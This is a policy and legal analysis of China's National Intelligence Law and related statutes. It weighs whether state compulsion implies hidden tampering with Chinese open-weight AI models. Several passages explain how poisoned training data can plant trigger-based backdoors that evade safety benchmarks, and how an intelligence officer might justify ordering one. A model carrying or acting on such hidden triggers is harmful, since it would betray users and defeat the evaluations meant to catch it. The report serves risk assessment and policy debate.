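# China's legal power to compel technology firms, the record of its use, and what it implies about tampering with AI models

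## The question and the terms needed to answer it

China's National Intelligence Law, passed in June 2017, requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. For some years Western governments cited that duty mainly as a reason to keep Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, out of their phone networks. They now cite it against Chinese AI models as well. Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish capable models that anyone can download, and American firms build products on them. The worry is that Chinese law lets the state compel these companies, so their models may carry hidden behaviour that the state ordered.

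People currently draw this inference. On November 20, 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' reliance on Chinese models, as the House Select Committee on China announced in *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). In the foreword to the results, the chairmen of that committee and of the House Committee on Homeland Security write that the models' developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". One finding is that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

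Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that Chinese developers are subject to the intelligence law, and that anyone who builds on their models without independent checks inherits whatever flaws or "deliberately engineered backdoors" the models might contain. Estimating even a rough probability of such tampering requires knowing which part of the Chinese state could request it, what exactly the request would be, and how it would compare with the requests that outsiders know about.

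### Who can ask a company for what

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence service. It spies abroad and hunts spies at home. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), it oversees the secret police and reports to the Communist Party's top political-legal body. Its officers can ask a company for help with intelligence or counter-espionage work, such as a customer's records or access to equipment. Outsiders seldom hear of these requests because the intelligence law also obliges those who help to keep the work secret. The law does not name the agencies it empowers, but the MSS is an obvious candidate, as is the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the national police. Police bureaus ask companies for user data in criminal investigations, including political ones, and can inspect the companies' networks.

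The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and AI services. It can order a platform to delete posts, and a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must follow its rules on what the chatbot may say. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecoms and internet businesses. Chinese rules require a company that learns of a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit, to report it to MIIT.

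The Party stands above all four. It chooses the ministers, keeps committees inside many large companies, and can convey what it wants without a statute. Trade officials can also apply pressure. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes a Chinese export-control investigation of Manus, an AI startup with links to the American company Meta, over its efforts to leave the country and escape Beijing's control (FDD 2026). Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes it as certain that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing models "through legal or other means".

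In this report, "compulsion" means a state demand that a company cannot refuse without serious consequences, whether or not the official cites a law. An executive who gets a call from the MSS has to consider licences, export approvals and perhaps personal liberty, and would probably not begin by asking which article of the law applies. A careful legal reading can therefore settle only part of the question, even if it finds the intelligence law narrower than its critics fear.

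### Open weights and backdoors

A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it learned in training, as Sharma (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, distinguishes these from fully open-source models, whose makers also release the code and training data. Most models called "open" come with only the weights, so users receive billions of numbers without a full account of how they arose, and cannot tell from them what the model will do in every situation. Someone who controls part of the training data can exploit this. Staheli (2026), in testimony to the same commission, describes how altered data can cause a model to learn associations its makers never intended. If the association involves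 a rare phrase or circumstance, called the trigger, the model behaves normally until the trigger appears and then misbehaves. Fedasiuk points out that such a model can pass leading safety benchmarks because they do not happen to contain the trigger.

Behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor, but the word has an older meaning in computer security, and the two kinds of backdoor carry different risks. China's MSS used the older meaning when it warned Chinese users of relay services, which pass their requests on to foreign AI models, that some relays contained backdoors. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) defines these as hidden ways past a system's login and security controls. Altered weights do not by themselves give anyone access to a system. They sit in a file on the user's machine and do nothing until a program feeds them text. They can cause harm only through the model's output,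 such as flawed code that a programmer accepts, or through its actions, if the user has given it tools that can send files or run commands. This report uses "backdoor" for any hidden behaviour or access that only someone who knows the trigger or key can use.

### Four acts that the word "compel" covers

Officials and commentators who warn that Beijing can compel a company may mean any of four acts. The table describes each one.

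| Act | What the company does | Basis in published Chinese rules | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | Hands over records it holds or can collect | Explicit duties | Little, unless a prosecution or leak reveals it |
| Content removal | Deletes or blocks material, or withdraws an app | Explicit duties | A great deal, since users notice what has gone |
| Vulnerability reporting | Tells the authorities about a flaw in a product | Explicit duties | The rule, but rarely the individual reports |
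| Covert product change | Alters a product at the state's request and hides this from users | No duty by that name; an order would have to rest on general duties to assist | Possibly the altered product itself, if someone looks in the right place |

Model tampering, the act that the inference is about, is a covert product change made to an AI model's training or weights.

Public argument often conflates handing over users' data with tampering with a model. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, warns that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" and, in the next sentence, that Chinese AI companies could turn over data to their government if asked. Both may be true, but they concern separate acts under separate conditions. Whether a developer can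 hand over a user's data depends on who runs the model. A company that runs downloaded weights on American hardware sends no data to China, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) acknowledges even while arguing for restrictions on Chinese models. A company that uses the developer's own servers does send it data, and Fedasiuk notes that a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model could carry up to 100,000 words of code, documents and earlier conversation. Tampering would be present in the weights in both cases, so a company that moves a model onto its own servers largely removes the risk to its data but is still exposed to any tampering.

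Censorship is harder to classify. Chinese models are released with some political discipline built into their weights, as Webster observes, so the state already shapes how they behave. But it does so through published rules, and users can see much of the result by asking about a forbidden subject. That makes censorship closer to content removal carried out during training than to a covert product change. A slant that a developer built in at the state's request, and that users could not notice, would not fit clearly into either category.

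A company's record on one act is not a reliable guide to the others, because evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an analyst learns that a Chinese AI company gave the police a user's chat logs. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a company that had tampered with its model would hand over the logs 99% of the time, and one that had not would do so 95% of the time. The odds of tampering then rise by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so odds of 1 to 100 become 1.04 to 100. Wherever nearly every company complies with ordinary data requests, learning that one more has complied provides very little evidence about whether it tampered with its models.

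Tampering with a model is also harder and riskier than handing over logs, which takes a few employees and is then finished. Tampering requires people with access to training and leaves evidence in every copy of the model, including those held by foreign researchers. The company cannot undo it by recalling a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded. One proven case could end a company's business abroad. A government might accept that risk, but a habit of asking for chat logs does not show that it would.

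Vulnerability reporting comes closest to tampering in its effect, because the state may learn of a way into a product before users can protect themselves. A flaw the maker has not yet fixed is called a zero-day, and is valuable to any intelligence service. Reporting still differs from tampering because the company did not create the flaw deliberately. A state with a steady supply of accidental flaws may even have less reason to order deliberate ones, which are riskier to create and more embarrassing if discovered.

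The other acts still help show whether companies can refuse. If firms hand over data whenever officials ask, and never win when they object, then a firm ordered to tamper would probably have trouble resisting. It remains unknown whether anybody gives such orders.

### Other ways to get the same thing

Compulsion is also only one of five ways a state can get what it wants from a company, and the other four do not require an intelligence law.

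A state can buy a company instead of compelling it. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for years the firm sold rigged equipment to other governments. Managers may also help voluntarily, out of patriotism or in hope of favour. The line between voluntary help and compulsion is blurred, and the test is what would have happened if they had refused. A state can infiltrate the staff without the employer's knowledge. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Finally, a state can hack the company, as Russian intelligence did with SolarWinds, an American software firm whose customers installed the intruders' code in 2020 as part of a routine update.

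The last two are especially important for AI models because an attacker may need to alter only a small number of documents. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and the UK government's AI institute in which as few as 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in a mid-sized model with 13 billion parameters. An employee acting alone might be able to insert that many, and so might an outsider, since developers gather much of their training text from the public internet. A backdoor in a Chinese model would therefore not show that Beijing had compelled the developer, or that the developer knew about it.

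The routes also matter for comparing Chinese models with American ones. Chinese jurisdiction raises the risk from compulsion, and probably also the risk from voluntary help that a firm gives because it knows it could be compelled. Infiltration and hacking threaten American developers too, and Chinese intelligence has strong reasons to try both. A buyer who avoids Chinese models therefore avoids the risks that come from Chinese jurisdiction but still faces those from infiltration and hacking.

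### Can it, does it, has it?

Inferring from Chinese law that a model has been tampered with requires answering three questions, each with different evidence. The first is whether the state can compel a company to change a product covertly. The evidence for this is in statutes, the powers of the agencies and the fate of companies that resist. The second is whether the state does this in practice, which has to be judged from known cases, with some allowance for the ones that stay secret. The third is whether it has done so to an AI model. Only evidence about particular models can answer this, such as a trigger that works, altered training data, a document or a witness. A trigger would still need other evidence connecting it to the state.

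Governments sometimes act on the first answer alone. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department prohibited the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. According to Just Security, the department reasoned that Russian law compelled cooperation with the intelligence services and the software had privileged access to users' systems, so the risk was unacceptable however well the product worked. A Commerce rule of January 2025 on connected vehicles likewise covers technology from entities subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. In a July 2026 letter quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the House chairmen raised a similar concern about dependence on models from "entities subject to PRC jurisdiction". Their final report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work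 and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

That can be a sensible way to run a government network. A ministry choosing between two adequate products may reject the one whose maker a rival state controls without estimating the probability of tampering, because it gives up little by choosing the other. This works less well for a hospital or small software firm for which the Chinese model is by far the cheapest, or for anyone deciding how much to spend on testing. They need to know how likely tampering is, and the state's power to order it is consistent with tampering in one model in two or in one in a million.

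Public evidence on the third question has been thin. American officials feared that Chinese models might contain hidden backdoors that could send out users' information, but Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that this fear "has never been established with any solid evidence". How reassuring that is depends on how hard people have looked and whether their methods could have found a backdoor.

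## What the National Intelligence Law requires of a company

The National Intelligence Law has 32 articles in the official Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017). The legislature passed it on June 27, 2017, and it took effect the next day. Lawmakers amended it in April 2018 without changing the numbering or the duties. The only visible difference between the current version and a machine translation of the original, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), is in Article 24, on resettling people who have helped with intelligence work. The departments that must assist with this now include those for veterans' affairs and medical insurance. JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), a translation that Japan's trade agency updated in March 2026, shows no later amendment.

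### The powers and the duties

Under Article 5, the agencies that can use the law are the state security organs (the MSS and its local branches), police intelligence and military intelligence. The CAC, China's internet regulator, and MIIT are not on the list, although Article 5 requires other state bodies to work closely with the intelligence agencies. If the CAC orders a company to change its chatbot's answers about Taiwan, the order must be based on other rules.

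Critics quote Article 7, which requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. This duty is general. To make a specific request, an officer would use Article 14, which allows agencies lawfully doing intelligence work to call on organizations and citizens for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation.

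Translators disagree about how strong the verb in Article 14 is. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) uses "may demand", Du and Yu (2020) use "may require", and *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, uses the softer "request". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can carry any of these meanings, but "require" is probably closest. Article 18 uses a more deferential verb, *tiqing*, for asking customs and border officials to waive inspections, so the drafters had a softer word available and chose not to use it for companies.

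Other articles grant narrower powers. Article 16 lets officers on a lawful task, once they have obtained approval and shown identification, enter restricted places, question people, and consult or take files, materials and items. At an AI company, that could include user records, training data and model weights. Article 17 lets officers use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and set up their own workplaces and equipment there if necessary. They must later return what they took or restore it to its original state, pay for its use and compensate the owner for damage. Article 15 allows "technical reconnaissance", meaning covert technical surveillance, after strict approval procedures. Article 12 lets agencies form cooperative relationships with people and organizations and commission work from them. By its wording, this arrangement is voluntary on both sides.

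The reach of these powers depends on what counts as intelligence work, which the law does not define. Article 10 allows agencies to use the necessary methods, means and channels inside and outside China. Article 11 directs them to collect information about acts that harm China's security or interests and that foreigners commit, direct, fund or collude in. Article 2 places all of this under the "overall national security concept" of Xi Jinping, China's leader, which Tanner reads as broad enough to cover almost any political, economic or cultural matter. Tanner contrasts the law with Executive Order 12333, a basic authority for American intelligence collection, which contains detailed definitions, limits and prohibitions.

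### Limits and penalties

The law also restrains the agencies, at least on paper. Article 8 requires them to respect human rights and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organizations. Article 19 forbids them to exceed or abuse their powers or to leak trade secrets and personal information, and Article 31 provides for punishing officers who do. The phrase "in accordance with law" appears in Articles 7, 10, 11, 14 and 16. The machine translation omits it from Article 10 and makes the approval requirement in Article 16 unclear, so someone relying on it would think the agencies have more freedom than the Chinese text gives them.

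A company would find these limits hard to use. Articles 12, 15, 16 and 17 also refer to "relevant state provisions", and Tanner warned that officials might circulate the detailed rules only internally, in which case managers could not check a demand against them. Article 27 gives anyone the right to report an agency that oversteps its authority, forbids retaliation, and requires whoever receives the complaint to investigate and report back. But Tanner notes that companies may be able to complain only to the agencies themselves, and that the law provides no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it. American companies have fought comparable demands in federal court.

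Article 28 sets the penalties for obstructing intelligence work. The intelligence agency may suggest that an offender's employer discipline them, or the state security organs or police may issue a warning or detain the offender for up to 15 days. If the obstruction amounts to a crime, the offender can face prosecution. Article 29 sets the same penalties for leaking secrets about intelligence work. Neither article provides for a fine or the loss of a business licence, so the most serious consequences fall on individual managers and staff. Because the state security organs can impose detention themselves, the ministry that makes a demand may also punish resistance to it.

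### From "enterprises" to "organizations"

Article 6 of the draft that the legislature published for comment on May 16, 2017 listed enterprises among those who had to help, alongside state organs, the armed forces, political parties, social organizations, public institutions and citizens. It became Article 7 of the final law, which lists only "organizations and citizens".

Tanner sees the change as a concession but doubts that it would bring foreign businesses much relief. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a report by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, takes the opposite view, that the change replaced a list with a catch-all. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a briefing for the Swedish National China Centre, agrees that the legislature avoided specifying types of organization so that none would fall outside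 the law.

The rest of the text favours the broader reading. Article 24 names state-owned enterprises when it assigns them a task, which suggests that the drafters meant something wider by "organization". Article 19 forbids agencies to leak trade secrets, which they would mostly learn from businesses. The drafters may well have meant to make the law look milder, but a company that argued it was not an "organization" would find very little support in the text.

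### Defence and offence

Tanner mainly argues that the law moved the public's obligations from defence to offence. The Counterespionage Law of 2014 required organizations to prevent and stop espionage against China, while the 2017 law obliges them to help Chinese agencies gather intelligence. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University disputed this kind of reading in the Financial Times in 2019, arguing that Article 7 does not authorize pre-emptive spying and that national intelligence work must be defensive. Gu called Western fears of Party influence over Chinese companies "overblown". Bonnie Girard quotes and rejects that description in *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019).

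On the text alone, the claim that the law is purely defensive is weak. Gu's best support is Article 11, which is entirely about harmful acts with a foreign connection and how to prevent, stop and punish them. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law who wrote *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024) for the website China Law Translate, also considers that article the strongest indication of what intelligence work means. But Article 11 requires agencies to collect intelligence on those acts without limiting them to it. Article 2 says intelligence work is also meant to inform major national decisions, which is what foreign intelligence services everywhere do, and Article 10 has the agencies work abroad. Articles 23 to 25 provide rescue, resettlement and death benefits for people who come to harm while helping, and the Canadian paper describes these as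 possible signs that China will take better care of its agents when an operation ends.

Tanner's account of a shift in 2017 also needs qualifying, because the duty to give active help is older. The National Security Law of 2015 already required citizens to give "necessary support and assistance" to state security, police and military organs, according to a summary by China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law. The 2017 law applied a similar duty specifically to intelligence work and gave the agencies an article to cite when asking for help.

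Even a purely defensive law would only partly reassure foreign users of Chinese software. If Gu is right, Article 14 could not support an order to plant a backdoor for stealing an American company's designs, but it might still support an order to plant one for identifying foreigners whom Beijing regards as a threat. The Canadian paper notes that the 2017 rules implementing the Counterespionage Law treat "fabricating or distorting facts" as a possible espionage-related offence, and that Chinese officials have used such language about foreign discussion of human rights.

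### Whether a company may refuse

Daum makes the most careful case that the law demands less than its critics think. Daum argues that Article 7 has no enforcement mechanism of its own and that the law's penalties apply only to obstruction. The words "in accordance with law" may also make the article subject to other statutes, such as China's Personal Information Protection Law, that restrict what a company can hand over. Daum finds it far from clear that the article was meant to make people actively help gather information.

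The Chinese text offers some basis for distinguishing refusal from obstruction. Article 7 uses three verbs for helping, and Article 28 uses a different one, *zu'ai*, for getting in the way. A manager who declines to write software has failed to help but has arguably not hindered an officer. The drafters did not make it an offence to refuse assistance, although other Chinese statutes do so for some data requests. But the law does not define obstruction, and Tanner observes that nothing in it separates obstruction from a mere failure to cooperate. No article gives a company the right to refuse. If an agency decides that a refusal has blocked its operation, the company can make a reasonable argument from the text that it has not broken the law, but there is no evident court that would hear it.

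*How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that companies such as Huawei would break the law by refusing a demand, which is plausible if the demand was lawful. It also claims that the law's purpose was to tell the Chinese people they "had no choice but to become intelligence collectors". The law's text does not support that second claim. Articles 7 and 14 oblige people to help the intelligence agencies, but neither requires anyone to spy on their own initiative.

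Daum writes that the narrow reading of the law does nothing to prevent the Chinese government from spying, and that a company would still find it difficult to meaningfully resist a direct request from the police or security services.

### Huawei's lawyers and their critics

The fullest public argument about product changes concerned Huawei. In May 2018, the company gave the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, sets out the opinion's main claims and other lawyers' responses. Zhong Lun argued that Huawei has no duty to install backdoors because no law empowers the authorities to demand them. It added that Chinese law protects a business's legitimate interests, and that the state can ask for help with counter-espionage only for clear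 and specific goals.

The first claim is literally true, since none of the law's 32 articles mentions backdoors or altering a product. But Lester Ross, a partner at the American law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoids the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. The duty in Article 14 is open-ended, so it is unclear whether an agency could ask for a backdoor under its general power, even without a specific power to order one. Zhong Lun replied that the law does not compel "malicious activities" and that a backdoor would violate the privacy principle in China's constitution.

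Its argument about legitimate interests relies on safeguards like those in Articles 8 and 19. Article 25 makes these safeguards look weaker, because it provides compensation to individuals and organizations that lose property by helping with intelligence work. The drafters evidently expected that helping would sometimes damage a company, and they chose to compensate the company rather than excuse it from the duty.

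Huawei also told the UK parliament that Clifford Chance, a London law firm, had reviewed the opinion. Clifford Chance said that it "provides a sound analysis", but that the firm "is not authorised to advise on PRC law". Sinopsis researchers saw the review, and their paper *Lawfare by proxy* reports a further disclaimer that it should not be taken as a legal opinion on Chinese law. The paper adds that one of the two Zhong Lun lawyers who wrote the opinion belongs to the Communist Party, and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment or prison. None of this refutes the opinion's reasoning, but it means that a Beijing firm would very likely have reached the same conclusion whether or not the law allowed such orders, so Zhong Lun's conclusion is poor evidence of what the law allows.

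Donald Clarke, a professor at George Washington University who specializes in Chinese law, criticized the opinion on other grounds. *Huawei* (2019), a blog post that reproduces Clarke's response, notes that Zhong Lun covered demands from the central government but not provincial or local ones. More fundamentally, Clarke argues that officials can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecution, and that China is a Leninist state that "does not recognize any limits to government power". Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, quotes Clarke's view that Chinese courts "are an arm of the state" and are not meant to check it. Huawei submitted a commissioned rebuttal calling Clarke's interpretation "misguided, and unsupported by evidence". According to the rebuttal, Huawei could sue if the government tried to force a backdoor on it, and a public database holds millions of cases in which firms challenged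 official acts. Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, also gave the FCC a statement largely supporting Huawei.

Those millions of lawsuits show that Chinese companies take officials to court, but Huawei needed a case in which a company resisted an intelligence agency. Yang found no public example of a company refusing such an agency's requests other than by leaving China. An unnamed partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang, "China does not have such a litigation path." A Zhong Lun spokesperson answered that it was normal to find no precedent because such cases are rare. Secrecy could also explain the lack of public examples, since a company that described a demand in a public court filing might commit the offence in Article 29.

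Clarke's argument is strong on whether the state could force a company to comply, but it also weakens the position of people who cite the law against Chinese firms. If legal text does not constrain the Party, a clause that gives it permission matters little too, and the case for distrusting those firms has to rest on how officials treat companies in practice.

In June 2020 the FCC designated Huawei a national security threat in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), which barred telecoms companies from spending a federal subsidy on Huawei equipment. The FCC found Huawei "susceptible to coercion, both legal and political". Its example of legal pressure was the National Intelligence Law, and its examples of political pressure included threats and control over subsidies. It also relied on Huawei's ties to the Chinese state and on known security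 flaws in the company's equipment. The FCC's examples of what the Chinese government could demand from communications companies were customer information and network traffic information, both of which involve disclosing data. It cited Mannheimer Swartling's report for this, although the Swedish firm had expressly excluded the substance of the law's requirements from the report's scope.

### Companies and people outside China

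Mannheimer Swartling examined whether the law treats companies differently depending on where their parent is based. The firm read an English version literally and applied principles of public international law, without trying to predict how Chinese authorities would interpret the text. It concluded that the law covers every company established in China, including the subsidiaries of foreign groups. The law does not cover their foreign parents, because a company's nationality generally depends on where it has its headquarters. The firm added that a Chinese subsidiary normally has no power to make its parent comply.

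Whether the law binds a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries is more contested. Zhong Lun maintained that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China "are not subject to the territorial jurisdiction" of the law. Zhang Yesui, then a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, said that Beijing asks companies to obey local laws abroad. Mannheimer Swartling replies that Article 7 has no geographical limit, whereas China's Cybersecurity Law expressly applies only within Chinese territory. This argument is modest, because the omission may only mean that the usual territorial rule applies. Article 10 mentions work outside China, but it concerns where the agencies operate and does not specify who must help them there.

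The firm also argues that a Chinese parent company, which is plainly subject to the law, can give its subsidiary instructions or replace the managers. This argument does not depend on how far the law extends. Clarke makes the same point about ownership, and Paul Haswell, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong, told Yang that territory was "a red herring" because a company that refuses the state will face consequences whatever the law provides. These are good reasons to think that the state can influence a foreign subsidiary, but they do not show that it has jurisdiction there. In the U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *Interview with Donald Clarke*, Clarke draws this distinction for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which is registered in the Cayman Islands. He says that operating in China exposes ByteDance to government pressure, but that this is "not the same as having legal jurisdiction".

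The literal reading is even broader for individuals. Mannheimer Swartling and Carlsson both conclude that the duty applies to Chinese citizens abroad. Carlsson adds that China does not recognize dual nationality and may not respect a person's decision to give up Chinese citizenship. The Chinese authorities say, for example, that Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen, has resumed Chinese nationality. Carlsson also thinks that citizenship often matters less in practice than whether someone has relatives or property in China that officials can threaten. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warns that Chinese security laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American companies in China to assist with intelligence.

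None of this justifies the Cipher Brief article's recommendation to treat every Chinese engineer as a suspect. The duty applies equally to more than a billion people, so it cannot help an employer tell which of them, if any, an agency has approached.

Most of the dispute over the law's territorial reach matters less for AI models than it did for Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are based in China, and an intelligence officer trying to influence their training would deal with people there. Territory could matter more for a startup that has moved its headquarters abroad but kept engineers in China. On Mannheimer Swartling's reading, the law would still cover the Chinese office but not a genuinely foreign parent.

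### What an order to alter a model would rest on

Suppose a Ministry of State Security officer asks a Chinese developer to train a hidden trigger into its next open-weight model. Article 16 would let the officer look at the training data and copy it, but not change anything. Article 17 lets officers borrow vehicles, communications equipment and premises, which they must return or restore, so it does not easily extend to a permanent change to a product.

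Article 15 comes closer. If the trigger made a model send out a user's files, the MSS might classify the trigger as technical reconnaissance, obtain approval internally, and then use Article 14 to ask the developer for help. A trigger that made the model write insecure code would fit less easily, because the flaw would gather no information until someone exploited it. A hidden political slant would fit least well because it would look more like propaganda than intelligence work, although under the Canadian paper's interpretation, the law's vague language covers activities that support state security as well as the collection of information.

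In each case the officer would ultimately rely on Article 14, which does not define "support, assistance and cooperation". The developer's lawyer could argue that the drafters spelled out the power to borrow a car, down to who pays for damage, and would surely have mentioned a power to sabotage a product used around the world. The lawyer could add that the help must be "necessary", and that destroying a company's reputation abroad hardly protects its lawful interests. The officer could answer that Article 14 exists to cover needs the drafters did not list. Both positions are arguable, but the wording lets the officer make the request sound lawful. That may be all the officer needs, because Articles 7 and 29 would prevent the developer from seeking support in public.

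An intelligence officer might also bypass the company. Tanner warned in 2017 that agencies could approach a firm's staff as individual citizens, who have the same duties to help and to keep quiet. If one engineer with access to the training data agreed, the company's executives could honestly deny any tampering. This would still be compulsion if the engineer could not safely refuse, but it would look just like infiltration to the employer.

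### Older than the law

People who disagree about how to read the National Intelligence Law largely agree that it changed little in practice. The Canadian paper says that it "codifies existing practice", but notes some new principles, mainly in how the state organizes and coordinates intelligence work. Tanner points out that earlier statutes, particularly the Counterespionage Law, had already granted most of the powers of entry and inspection that alarmed the press. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017) describes the law as partly an effort to catch up, consolidating practices and structures that other countries built decades ago. Carlsson writes that the law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens, who already found it hard to resist the authorities because of how power works in China. Daum, who reads the text far more narrowly than Tanner, reaches much the same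 conclusion in the title of the 2024 article.

The law's date is therefore a poor guide to when the risk began. A Chinese company was probably about as exposed to a demand from the MSS in 2016 as in 2018, and repealing Article 7 would do little to protect it now. Sinopsis suggests that Western governments still cite the law so often because, in a public document, it is easier to quote a Chinese statute than to explain how the Chinese political system produces the same obligation, or to reveal classified information about actual incidents.

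## What the counter-espionage, cybersecurity and data laws add

When officials want data, four statutes besides the National Intelligence Law require companies to cooperate and penalize those that refuse. A company that declines to help under the National Intelligence Law can argue that it has obstructed nobody, but that argument is much weaker under these statutes.

### Demands for data

The Counter-Espionage Law dates from 2014, and the legislature rewrote much of it in April 2023. The current version, which appears in English in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), took effect that July and puts the state security organs in charge of counter-espionage work. Under Article 26, their officers may consult and take documents, data and other materials for this work, and the people and organizations concerned must cooperate. The officers first need approval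 from the head of a state security office in a city large enough to have districts, or of a higher office. With the same approval, Article 25 lets them examine electronic equipment and programs. If they find a danger to national security, they must order the owner to correct it, and they may seal or seize the equipment if the owner refuses. Article 41 requires telecom operators and internet service providers to give "necessary support and assistance" in espionage investigations.

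Some of these provisions predate the 2023 revision. Mondaq's *Data Protection And Cybersecurity Alert* (2023) compares the two versions. The 2014 text already let officers inspect equipment and take files, and it barred anyone from refusing to provide evidence in an espionage investigation, a rule now in Article 32. The revision added data and programs to what officers can examine or take, and it created the specific duty for telecom and internet companies. It also tightened the procedure by requiring city-level approval to inspect equipment.

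The new definition of espionage probably matters more. The old one centred on state secrets and intelligence. The definition now also covers acting for foreigners to steal or illegally provide other documents and data "related to national security or interests". Cyberattacks on state bodies and some spying on third countries from Chinese territory count too. ODNI's *Safeguarding Our Future*, a 2023 notice from the office of the US intelligence director, points out that the law leaves these terms undefined, so almost any document could qualify. Articles 32 and 41 apply to investigations of espionage, so the wider definition gives the MSS more occasions to demand help.

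The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers more than espionage. Article 35, in the *Translation* (2021) by Stanford University's DigiChina project, allows the police and state security organs to obtain data to safeguard national security or investigate crimes, provided they go through "strict approval procedures". Organizations and individuals must cooperate. The law defines data as any record of information, which would include chat logs, training data and model weights. Under Article 48, a company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and its responsible managers face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each. Article 59 of the Counter-Espionage Law applies the same penalties to companies that refuse state security organs access to data.

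Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval. In serious cases, a company can lose its licence and be fined up to 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum fine for refusing Chinese officials' requests for data.

The Cybersecurity Law covers the widest range of companies. Its duties apply to "network operators", defined as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services, so any company that runs a chatbot would count. Article 30 requires them to give technical support and assistance to the police and state security organs for lawful work on national security and crime. Older commentary cites this duty as Article 28, which was its number until the law's first amendment took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Article 28 now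 covers security testing and the publication of security information.

CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, omits the article that sets the penalty for refusing. It appears as Article 70 in a Japanese translation of the National People's Congress text and in a rough machine translation, NIAID's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025). Officials first order the company to correct its behaviour. If it still refuses, or the case is serious, the fines are the same as under the Data Security Law. Article 30 obliges companies to help with lawful work but does not give the intelligence services standing access to their systems, so the American notice overstates the law when it claims that data stored in China must be accessible to those services.

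These fines would hardly trouble a large company, since 500,000 yuan is about $74,000 at the exchange rate in CSET's translation. But the Counter-Espionage Law gives the MSS other ways to apply pressure. Article 54 lets state security organs advise regulators to suspend a company's business or revoke its licences. The article mainly punishes espionage, but the paragraph that contains this power covers any violation of the Counter-Espionage Law. Under Article 33, the ministry can stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they might harm national security abroad. A founder who needs to meet foreign investors may fear an exit ban more than a fine.

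### Decryption and technical interfaces

The Counterterrorism Law took effect on January 1, 2016, and lawmakers amended it in 2018 (NPC Observer, *Counterterrorism Law of the People's Republic of China*). Article 18 requires telecom operators and internet service providers to give police and state security organs "technical interfaces, decryption and other technical support and assistance" (quoted in Fortune, 2015) to prevent or investigate terrorism. The article sets out no approval procedure of its own. According to Winston & Strawn, an American law firm, companies that break the law face fines of 200,000 to 500,000 yuan, or more in serious cases, and their managers face fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Officials can also detain offenders.

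An earlier draft would have gone further by requiring companies to install technical interfaces "in the design, construction, and operation" of their services, according to an article on Mondaq, which calls this the "Backdoor Requirement". Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, confirms that the legislature dropped it, along with duties to register encryption keys with the government and to keep Chinese users' data inside the country.

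That history helps Chinese companies somewhat, because the drafters wrote a duty to build access into products and the legislature chose to leave it out. The drafters would have had less need for the clause if they had thought the general duties to assist already covered such changes. But the draft described a public requirement for a whole industry, and dropping it does not establish that an agency is barred from making a secret request to one company.

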